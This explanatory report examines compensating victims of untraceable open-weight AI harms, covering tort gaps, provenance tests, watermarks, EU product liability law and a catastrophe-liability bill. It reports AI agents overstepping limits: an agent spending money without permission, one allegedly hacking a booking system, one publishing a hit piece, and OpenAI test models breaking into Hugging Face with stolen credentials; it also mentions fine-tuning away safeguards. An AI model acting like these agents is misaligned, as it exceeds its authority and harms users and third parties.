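# Compensating victims when harm comes from untraceable open-weight AI models

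## The problem: a victim with no one to sue

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Researchers, companies and hobbyists use such models for many ordinary purposes, and a few people use them to hurt others. A victim can in principle sue for compensation, but the person who ran the model may be anonymous or penniless, and the organisation that released it may have broken no legal duty. Lawmakers have addressed similar gaps with compensation funds, which pay victims under set rules without requiring them to win a lawsuit first. Many countries have one for people injured by uninsured drivers, and the United States has one for vaccine injuries. As of December 2026, no fund appears to exist for victims of open-weight AI, so the arguments for and against one rest on those older schemes and on proposals.

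### Open weights, fine-tuning and AI agents

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers until the model makes fewer mistakes on a huge set of examples. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts. But the finished weights are computer files that cost almost nothing to copy.

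A closed model stays on its maker's servers. People type into an app, or their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and users receive only its answers. The maker can watch for abuse, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. It often also has an account name and payment card details, which a court can order it to hand over.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that releases weights cannot monitor how people use the model or attribute a particular misuse to a source, which makes harm harder to remedy afterwards. Their claim is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. A developer also cannot withdraw weights after releasing them. NTIA, the US agency that advises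 the president on telecommunications policy, pointed out in 2024 that a website can delete its copy of a model, but people who already have the weights can go on sharing them.

Even a closed provider sees little of what its customers do with the answers, as Tse and colleagues concede, and its safeguards can be bypassed, though it can at least patch them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two leading closed models.

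Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small part of the original cost. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can fine-tune one to handle their language. The same technique can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Only one person has to do this, because others can then copy and share the altered model. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data also sometimes removes the safeguards by accident. So the original developer, meaning the organisation that trained and released the base model, may be several steps removed from the version that did the damage. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those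 to come mainly from well-resourced people, but a small model is enough to fake a photograph.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts how Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard OpenAI had built to prevent this. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The losses were trivial, and in the eggs case, at least, it was clear whose agent had caused them.

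### What a tort claim needs

A tort is a wrongful or injurious act for which the injured person can claim a remedy, usually money, in a civil court. The details vary between countries and between US states, but the requirements for receiving payment are roughly the same everywhere.

A lawsuit needs a defendant, which must be a person or an organisation and so cannot be an AI system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares an AI system to a dog, which the law also treats as an object. If the dog bites someone, its owner is held responsible. This works well as long as someone can find the owner.

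Then there must be a wrong or a defect. In negligence, the most common kind of tort, the injured person shows that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. Product liability, as Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets it out, asks instead whether a commercial seller sold something in a defective condition. If it did, the seller pays even if it was careful, which makes this a form of strict liability. (Weights that a developer gives away for nothing fit the word "sold" rather badly.)

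The victim must next show causation, which means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between them was direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably foreseen the injury. This is often the hard part in AI cases. The company that built a system knows far more about it than the person it injured, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) interprets recent European reforms as an acknowledgement that victims start at a disadvantage on evidence. Several parties may also share responsibility, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the "many hands problem".

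The claimant must also have suffered a kind of harm the law recognises. Courts readily award money for bodily injury or property damage, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are warier of negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue.

The last requirement, that the defendant has money to collect, is not part of the legal test. But a court judgment only gives the victim a right to be paid, so the victim can collect no more than the defendant has.

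### Four ways to go unpaid

In the simplest case, the victim does not know who the wrongdoer is. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is difficult to trace AI-generated content to the person who made it, and harder with open-weight models for technical reasons. A victim who cannot identify the wrongdoer usually cannot get as far as arguing about fault.

In other cases, the victim can identify the wrongdoer, but the wrongdoer has little or no money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they cannot pay some or all of the damages a court would award. This can happen with companies too. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, reached a valuation of $1 billion within about a year of its launch. Families then sued, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to suicide and self-harm among teenagers, and early in 2026 it agreed to settle five of the cases, according to Egypt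 Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The company planned to auction its assets, with a $20 million bid from Disney as the starting point. The families could easily identify whom to sue because this was a hosted service with a known owner, but it is unclear how much anyone with an open claim will collect.

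A wrongdoer who can be identified and can afford to pay may still be in another country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the real enforcement problem is offshore facilities, and companies and customers that US law cannot easily reach. The article is about banning dangerous models, but the same problem applies to claims for damages. The victim would have to sue abroad, or win at home and then persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. For a loss of $30,000, legal fees could easily exceed the value of the claim.

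Finally, the defendant may be known, solvent and within reach, but have done nothing the law counts as wrong. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though nobody has quite settled what counts as careful practice. European law also leaves a gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

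Victims of open-weight models will often face the first and last of these obstacles together. They cannot identify the user, and although they can usually find the original developer, they would probably lose a case against it.

The reason a victim goes unpaid also limits which kind of fund could help. A guarantee fund pays only in place of a liable person who is unknown, uninsured or insolvent. If nobody was at fault, there is no liable person and the fund doesn't pay. A victim in that position needs a no-fault scheme, which pays for a defined kind of injury regardless of who was to blame.

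### Three invented cases

The people and figures in these cases are made up, though each has real counterparts.

**Case A.** A schoolteacher discovers sexual images of herself online. Somebody took photographs from her school's website, ran them through an open-weight image model that a stranger had fine-tuned on pornography, and posted the results from a throwaway account. She spends $15,000 on therapy and on a firm that hunts down copies, and loses $20,000 in pay while on leave. She never learns who did it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid report, but it does not compensate her for the $35,000. Her situation is not unusual. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

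**Case B.** An architects' practice with nine staff finds on Monday that its project files and backups are gone. The traces point to an AI agent running on an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody had removed. Nobody demands a ransom, and it is unclear whether anyone told the agent to destroy the data or whether it did so while pursuing another task. Rebuilding the files costs $60,000. The practice also loses contracts worth $120,000, a kind of loss that courts treat with suspicion. In July 2026, a model under test at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reported, but Hugging Face, unlike the practice, knew whose model it was.

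**Case C.** A man with a heart condition asks a health chatbot about his tablets, and it tells him he can safely double the dose. He collapses. His hospital bills and lost wages come to $250,000. He has the conversation on his phone and knows which start-up made the chatbot, so his evidence is much better than the teacher's or the architects'. Then the start-up goes bankrupt. After the lenders with first claim on its assets are paid, $2 million remains to meet $40 million of other claims, so he receives five cents on the dollar, or $12,500. The start-up built the chatbot by fine-tuning an open-weight model. The model's original developer is financially strong, but it had no part in the fine-tuning and had never heard of the start-up.

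### What a compensation scheme is for

According to the Congressional Research Service, tort law serves at least three purposes: it compensates the injured, deters harmful conduct and punishes wrongdoers. A fund that pays because the wrongdoer is missing can hardly punish him, so that purpose mostly doesn't apply. Two others replace it, which leaves four purposes by which schemes can reasonably be judged.

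The first and most obvious aim is to pay victims, which covers how many people get money, how much and how soon. The second is deterrence, which means giving whoever could have prevented the harm a reason to do so next time. How far a charge on developers would do this is a separate economic question. The third is to spread losses, because a $250,000 loss can ruin one person but comes to only 25 cents each when shared among a million people. Courts have used a related argument to justify strict product liability, reasoning that a business can often bear or insure against a loss better than the customer it injured. The fourth aim is to keep running costs low, since money spent on lawyers, experts and claims staff does not reach victims.

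Haykel sorts policies for agents along similar lines, with liability as a stick that deters harm and no-fault compensation as a net that brings quick relief, and leaves open how best to combine them. Combining them is difficult because deterrence and quick relief conflict.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year suffer what happened to the teacher in case A, that a fund pays each of them $20,000, and that ten developers of image models finance it equally. Under a lenient rule, a claimant only has to show that the images exist and are fake, which costs $1,000 a claim to check. All 1,000 people get paid, and the total is $21 million, or $2.1 million per developer. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering sexual content out of training data as an increasingly effective barrier to making such images, but a developer that does this pays the same $2.1 million as one that doesn't.

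Now suppose the fund pays only when an expert can identify the developer whose model made the images, and then bills that developer. Careless developers pay more, so they have a reason to change. But if each examination costs $8,000 and identifies the developer in 150 of 1,000 claims, the fund spends $8 million on experts to pay out $3 million, and 850 people with genuine injuries get nothing.

Real funds face the same choice. The US vaccine fund makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). These claimants are paid without having to prove causation, which might take years. But the awards are poor evidence of which products did harm, and so a poor basis for charging one manufacturer more than another.

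## Where the trail from harm to wrongdoer breaks

The $8,000 examination in the example above shows only whose model made the images. The teacher in case A would probably rather know who posted them. A fund for AI victims might also want to check that AI made them at all, since photographs can be faked without it. So there are three separate things to find out: whether someone used AI, which base model it was, and who used it. Researchers have made good progress on identifying base models and some progress on detecting AI. But this research does very little to identify the user, and a victim who wants to sue needs that person's name.

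### Records from release to harm

An open-weight model usually passes through several hands before it hurts anyone. Most of the steps leave some kind of record.

| Step | Usual record | Who has it | How a victim could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Model page, licence, date | Original developer and hosting site | Look it up |
| Copying | Download logs, sometimes with an account | Hosting site, but nobody if people pass copies around privately | Court order |
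| Fine-tuning | Page for the new version, which may name its parent | Hosting site and whoever did the training | Look it up, or get a court order for the uploader's account details |
| Hosting | Customer account, payments, server logs | Cloud company or chatbot business, but nobody if the model runs on a home computer | Court order, if the logs still exist |
| Use | Prompts and outputs | Whoever ran the model | Court order against a business, or a police search of a private computer |
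| Harm | Posts, messages, network logs | The victim and the platform | Save their own copies, and get a court order for the platform's |

The records at the top of the table are the easiest to get but the least useful, and even they have large gaps. The site Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million collections of model files in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can state which model theirs came from, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. More than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

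A victim would normally start by trying to identify the person behind the account. In the United States, the teacher could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena ordering the platform to hand over its information about the account. English courts can make similar orders against a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. She would then need a second order against the internet provider, which may have deleted its logs by then. If all of this works, she gets the name of whoever pays for the connection, who may not be the person who made the images.

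She would follow the same route if the stranger had used Photoshop. With open weights, though, there may be no closed-model provider to ask for account and card details, and the only copy of the prompts may be on the stranger's computer. But open weights do not always make a user anonymous. A person who rents computers from a cloud company to run the model leaves an account and a payment record with that company. In case C, the patient knew from the start which company ran the chatbot.

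### How many deepfake models are there?

The best evidence of scale comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of the hosting site Civitai. It found 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models that depict an identifiable person. These had about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were small add-ons to a base model, and as few as 20 photographs are enough to train one. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A separate hand-labelled sample contained roughly 2,080 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

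These figures measure how many models were available, not how many people they harmed. The team generated no images and could not see what users did after downloading. Some downloads probably produced no images, while others may have produced thousands. The count also excludes privately shared models and anything after 2024.

The uploaders look easier to trace than the users. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the models, and one of them uploaded 975. Some uploaders also received tips through the site, and payments tend to leave records. But the uploader might never have heard of the teacher, and the average model had about 430 downloads. Even if she could work out which model someone used on her, and Civitai had a complete download log, she would have hundreds of suspects.

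### Testing a model's ancestry

A model ancestry test checks whether one model descends from another. This is possible because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the new version still resembles its parent. How well a test works depends mostly on what evidence the examiner has.

Two models are easiest to link when investigators have the weights of both. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units in a layer of a network could be in any order without changing what the network does. If two developers train models separately, there is no reason for unit 50 in one to resemble unit 50 in the other. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they were, so matching positions are strong evidence of common ancestry. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked on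 a model that had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only a small sample of each file. It found the right parent for 13 out of 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated ones. The benchmark is small, though, and by a standard statistical rule of thumb these results are compatible with missing one parent in five, or with a false match in one comparison out of 36. The tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent, because its makers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. Comparing weights also cannot reveal distillation, where someone trains a new model on an older model's answers, because the two have no weights in common.

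The bigger problem is that victims rarely have the weights. The architects in case B have some traces on their server, but the model that did the damage is on someone else's computer.

The patient in case C is better off, because he can question the chatbot for as long as it stays online. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends two models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. If the chatbot agrees with a candidate parent on 60% of prompts, for example, and with unrelated models on at most 40%, it is probably a descendant of that parent. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true ones. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide the connection. They also warn that two medical models can give similar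 answers because both are about medicine, so the test could match the chatbot in case C to the wrong parent.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, needs even less, using only one-word answers to identify a model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, for example, each language model gives some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Bruckner put ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages, for a total of $34.44. When checking whether a service was running a particular model, the method could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accept 7.3% of false ones. It was less reliable at naming the family of an unknown model, getting 59.5% right compared with 18.4% by chance. A fund that billed developers on this basis would bill the wrong family's developer about two times in five.

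Often the victim has only a piece of text, such as a threatening email. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether such text came from a particular model, using the order in which the model saw its training data. Models retain recent examples better than old ones. The original developer can therefore repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the text fits the real model unusually well. This can work with a few hundred tokens, about the length of an email. A version without retraining needs less computation but several hundred thousand tokens of text, about the length of several novels. Both versions require the developer's records of its training order, and a developer that expects to have to pay compensation has little reason to volunteer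 them.

### Watermarks that fade

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. For text, the software that runs the model usually creates this pattern by slightly favouring certain words. *MarkTune* (2025) points out that people who download an open-weight model can change that software. Researchers have therefore tried to build the pattern into the weights.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested one such watermark, called OpenStamp. The developer keeps a private copy of the model without the watermark. For each token in a suspicious text, the detector calculates the probability *q* that the marked model would have chosen it and the probability *p* for the unmarked one. It then adds up the logarithms:

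score = ln(*q*₁/*p*₁) + ln(*q*₂/*p*₂) + …

If 64 tokens are each 12% likelier under the marked model, the score is about 7.3. The chance that text from the unmarked model reaches a score of *t* is at most e^(−*t*), so a threshold of 7 would produce a false alarm at most once in about 1,100 texts. (This guarantee covers only text from that unmarked model. It does not cover text by people or by other AI models.)

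The detector still caught the watermark in 86–95% of marked texts after the researchers compressed the models by rounding their weights or deleting the smallest 30% of them. But after a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it caught only 29% for one model and 12% for the other. It raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked texts per model. So finding this watermark is good evidence that the marked model or a descendant wrote the text, but failing to find it is little evidence that neither did.

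A rival design in *OpenMarkX* (2025) also becomes harder to detect after fine-tuning. With the detector set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 92% of marked texts at first, 43% after some fine-tuning and 17% after more. If 1,000 people each sent a text to a fund and 100 of the texts came from the marked model, the detector would at first flag 92 of those 100, plus 9 of the other 900 by mistake. After the longer fine-tuning, it would flag 17 correctly and still 9 by mistake. About a third of its matches would then be wrong, which makes them a poor basis for billing anyone, whatever standard of proof the fund adopts.

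All these tests are for language models, so their error rates don't apply to the teacher's images. Even a perfect test for images would not identify who made them, because every copy of a released model has the same weights, and therefore the same ancestry and watermark. If 400,000 people have downloaded the model, the test narrows the search to those people and anyone they gave a copy to. A developer could in principle put a different mark in each download, but that would only identify the first person to receive the file.

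Ancestry tests and watermarks are therefore more useful for deciding which developer should pay into a fund than for finding the user.

### Number plates for agents

Some proposals for AI agents would let victims identify an agent's operator, meaning the person or company running it, without knowing anything about the model. The agent would attach an identifier to its messages, purchases and other requests, much as a car has a number plate. The identifier would point to a register entry containing the operator's legal name. Websites could check a digital signature to make sure that the identifier was genuine. A victim could then take the identifier to the registrar or a court to get the name. Stricter proposals would make it illegal to run an agent without registering first.

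Adding an identifier to an agent is fairly easy for closed models, because the provider runs the agent on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the operator has to add it, and the original developer cannot ensure that they do. Websites could help by turning away agents without identifiers, which would give someone who wants an agent to book flights a good reason to register. But this would not stop an agent that breaks into an architects' server, because it does not need permission to enter. Identifiers would not help the teacher either, because the person who hurt her may have posted the images by hand.

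Identifiers would probably work best for careless people who mean no harm, like the man whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system. Most people who intend to cause harm would stay out of the register. Some people also have good reasons to run software anonymously, so a register would probably have to keep names secret unless a court ordered their release.

### Two agents, two outcomes

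In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub suggested a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name. Willison (2026), who described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the account was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating such agents.

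At first nobody claimed the agent, and it stayed active on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It was also unclear whether an AI had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged" agent and noted that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

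The operator then came forward, as Shambaugh announced in a later post listed in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). A summary of that post on Longterm Wiki adds that the operator had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, but left the agent running for another six days. Shambaugh learned more because the operator volunteered the information. Otherwise, Shambaugh could have tried to get the account's details from GitHub through a court. Even an operator who confesses has to give a legal name before anyone can sue.

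The July intrusion at Hugging Face did far more damage, but the company was much better placed to investigate it. AI agents broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, had brought in outside forensic specialists and had gone to the police. It was confident that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they used, or even whether the model was closed or open-weight.

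OpenAI found the link between the break-in at Hugging Face and its own models. On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI drew attention to strange behaviour by models that the company was testing. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an account at a third company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies then compared notes and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced publicly that its models had carried out the break-in.

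The companies traced the attack to OpenAI by ordinary detective work, using stolen credentials, a server name and an account. Hugging Face already had the server name, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. But identifying it quickly depended on OpenAI having logs, noticing the problem and admitting its role. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no logs, and if the attack was deliberate, they are unlikely to contact the victim. The architects in case B would have only the evidence from their own systems, and a practice with nine staff may not have recorded much of it.

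Whether a harm is untraceable therefore depends on the victim's resources, the operator's behaviour and when someone asks. Hugging Face could not say who was responsible on July 16 but could five days later. If a fund had compensated Hugging Face in between, the fund would have needed recourse, the right to recover its money from the wrongdoer once someone finds them.

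## What liability law can reach before a fund is needed

If nobody can find the person who ran the model, the victim's lawyer will look for someone else to sue. The candidates are usually the original developer, anyone who modified the model, the site or cloud company that hosted it, and the business that offered it to the public (the deployer). Most of them are easier to find than an anonymous user, and some are rich. If the law already made them compensate victims, there would be little need for a fund.

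### Suing for carelessness

Suppose that cases A, B and C happen in the United States and the victims sue in negligence.

The original developer can reply to the teacher that somebody else made the images. American courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for a stranger's crime, although they sometimes do when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant made it easier. The teacher has a decent argument for liability, because anyone who releases an image model in 2026 knows what some people will do with it, and filtering sexual content out of the training data is a precaution that works fairly well. But she would first have to show whose model made the images, and a court might still blame the stranger who trained the model on pornography rather than the developer.

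The architects' claim is weaker because the developer built in safeguards and somebody removed them. The architects would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless, since developers know that people remove safeguards. A judge who accepted this argument would be treating almost every release of a capable open-weight model as careless, and many judges would prefer to leave that decision to lawmakers.

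The people who modified the models are more blameworthy. One trained a model on pornography, and another removed the safeguards from a model that could attack computers. But they are likely to be known only by a username and to have no assets.

A hosting site can be found and has money to pay damages, but in the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It is unclear whether this protects a site that distributes a model, as opposed to the images the model makes. A cloud company that only rented out the computers is even harder to hold liable, since it normally has no duty to check what its customers run.

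Deployers are the most promising defendants. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as part of Google's own business. The start-up in case C would probably make a similar argument, pointing to a line on its website that tells users to ask a doctor. The German case wasn't about medical injuries and doesn't bind American courts. The patient still has a good chance of winning, but the start-up can't pay him.

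### Europe's new product liability rules

European victims will soon have an easier route to compensation, at least on paper. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) confirm that this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud.

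The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. This matters more for open weights than for most goods, because people will keep copying the old files for years. However, if a company substantially modifies an old model and starts selling the modified version after that date, it counts as a new product.

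Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

#### Is an open-weight model covered at all?

Article 2(2) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts weights for other researchers is probably exempt. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid cloud service may not be, because supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity, as in the recitals' example of products handed out in a sponsorship campaign. The recitals also treat software as commercial if users pay for it with personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's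 security, compatibility or interoperability.

Whether open-weight models are open-source software in this sense is also debatable. The recitals describe software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on, but many developers publish the weights without the training code and attach a licence that forbids certain uses. No court has yet had a chance to rule on these questions.

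If the exclusion applies, liability for defects in free, non-commercial software falls on the company that builds it into a commercial product, not on whoever wrote it.

#### Which losses count

Article 6 lists the kinds of damage that the directive covers. The three cases come out very differently.

| Case | Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Therapy and removal of copies | $15,000 | Therapy, if she has a medically recognised condition. Removal costs probably not |
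| A | Lost pay | $20,000 | Yes, if it results from that condition |
| B | Rebuilding files | $60,000 | No |
| B | Lost contracts | $120,000 | No |
| C | Hospital bills and lost wages | $250,000 | Yes |

The teacher needs a diagnosis, because an invasion of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. The architects get nothing, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. The second rule would also exclude a self-employed architect. The drafters left out professional data partly because they feared too many lawsuits.

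Even with a diagnosis, the teacher has to show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, but the recitals limit this to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Making sexual images of a teacher without her consent is predictable, but it is unlawful in many countries.

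Article 13 helps the victim a little. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security hole. By analogy, if a court held that safeguards are defective when $200 of fine-tuning can remove them, the developer could not escape liability by blaming the person who removed them. But the victim would still need the court to find a defect, because Article 13 doesn't establish one.

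#### Modifiers, missing suppliers and foreign developers

Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model for free is probably not acting commercially, but one who collects tips for it might be.

The definition of a substantial modification creates a puzzle for open weights. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the hazard and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A conscientious developer will foresee that people will remove safeguards and will include this in its assessment. Read literally, the definition then implies that a person who removes them has not made a substantial modification and does not become a manufacturer.

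The meaning of control is also unclear. A manufacturer has control over a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and most open-weight licences expressly permit fine-tuning. So a victim could argue that the original developer remains responsible for every version it allowed people to make. The developer would answer that a general permission hardly amounts to control, and that it cannot force anyone to install a fix once the weights are out. The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, a reply to questions from members of parliament, treats control as a limit on strict liability, which fits the developer's view better. Still, the victim's reading follows the wording quite closely.

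Under Article 8(3), a victim who can't find a responsible company in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable, which gives distributors a reason to keep records. Online platforms can face the same duty, but only if consumers can buy from traders there and the average consumer would think the platform, or someone under its control, was the supplier. A site where hobbyists swap free models hardly fits that description. The rule also doesn't help the teacher identify the person who used the product, because it only covers those who supplied it.

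When ordinary goods from outside the EU cause harm, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. But when a user downloads model weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer. The Dutch government also admits that many foreign manufacturers fail to appoint a representative even when product safety law requires one.

#### Case C under the directive

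The patient has the best claim of the three. Article 15 bars the start-up from using its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person. A court can order the start-up to hand over evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the patient's case easier still, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

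None of that gives a bankrupt company the money to pay him, so he seeks compensation from the original developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both companies are liable, he can collect the whole $250,000 from either, instead of the $12,500 he gets from the bankruptcy.

The developer has several defences under Article 11. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights, or that the start-up's design was at fault. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. (Finland plans not to allow this last defence, while the Netherlands and Germany are keeping it, with an exception in Germany for genetic engineering products.)

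The developer's liability would depend largely on whether the fault was already in the base model. An expert could test this by putting the patient's question 1,000 times to both the start-up's chatbot and the unmodified base model. Suppose the chatbot recommends the double dose 100 times. If the base model does so 90 times, the fault was mostly there before fine-tuning. If it does so only twice, the start-up's fine-tuning almost certainly caused the problem, and the developer will probably escape liability unless its licence counts as control. In either case, the patient can claim against the developer only if it released the weights commercially and after 8 December 2026.

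### Permission to create a fund

Article 8(5) of the directive covers victims who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. To compensate them, member states may use existing national schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

This is optional for member states, and the preference about funding is weak, because the corresponding recital leaves the choice between public and private revenue entirely to them. The permission also covers only damage from defective products, so it would not help a victim of a model that worked as it should. But a government could probably still set up a broader fund, because the recitals leave insurance, social security and other compensation schemes outside the directive.

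No state appears to have used Article 8(5) for AI so far. The clearest evidence is the explanatory memorandum to the Dutch bill, Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), in which the government wrote that it had no such scheme and had decided not to create one. It cited a standing policy of not going beyond what EU rules require and a wish to avoid extra regulation, but did not argue against compensation funds themselves.

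There is less evidence from elsewhere. A June 2026 review of the member states by the law firm Faegre Drinker mentioned no compensation schemes, but it focused mainly on defences and rules of evidence. By then, only Hungary had finished implementing the directive, and 13 states had made no significant progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Faegre Drinker had described the German draft as a close, one-to-one copy of the directive, so the law is unlikely to create a new fund. A state could add one later.

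### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures that would be tougher on developers. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify developing and releasing the most powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that already includes blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable for any catastrophe its model caused.

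The bill would apply to companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. If several such companies contributed to a model, each would be liable for the full damage and could claim a share from the others. Hosts, deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt from this liability, but existing law would still apply to them.

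There is a special rule for open weights. A developer that releases them would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years. Nobody would need to find the user. On this point the bill goes much further than the European directive, since it treats the release itself as the dangerous act. (It is unclear how the five-year rule fits with another clause, which makes developers liable for *all* catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit on when the harm occurs.)

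But the harm has to be catastrophic, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm from one developer's models can be added up over 12 months.

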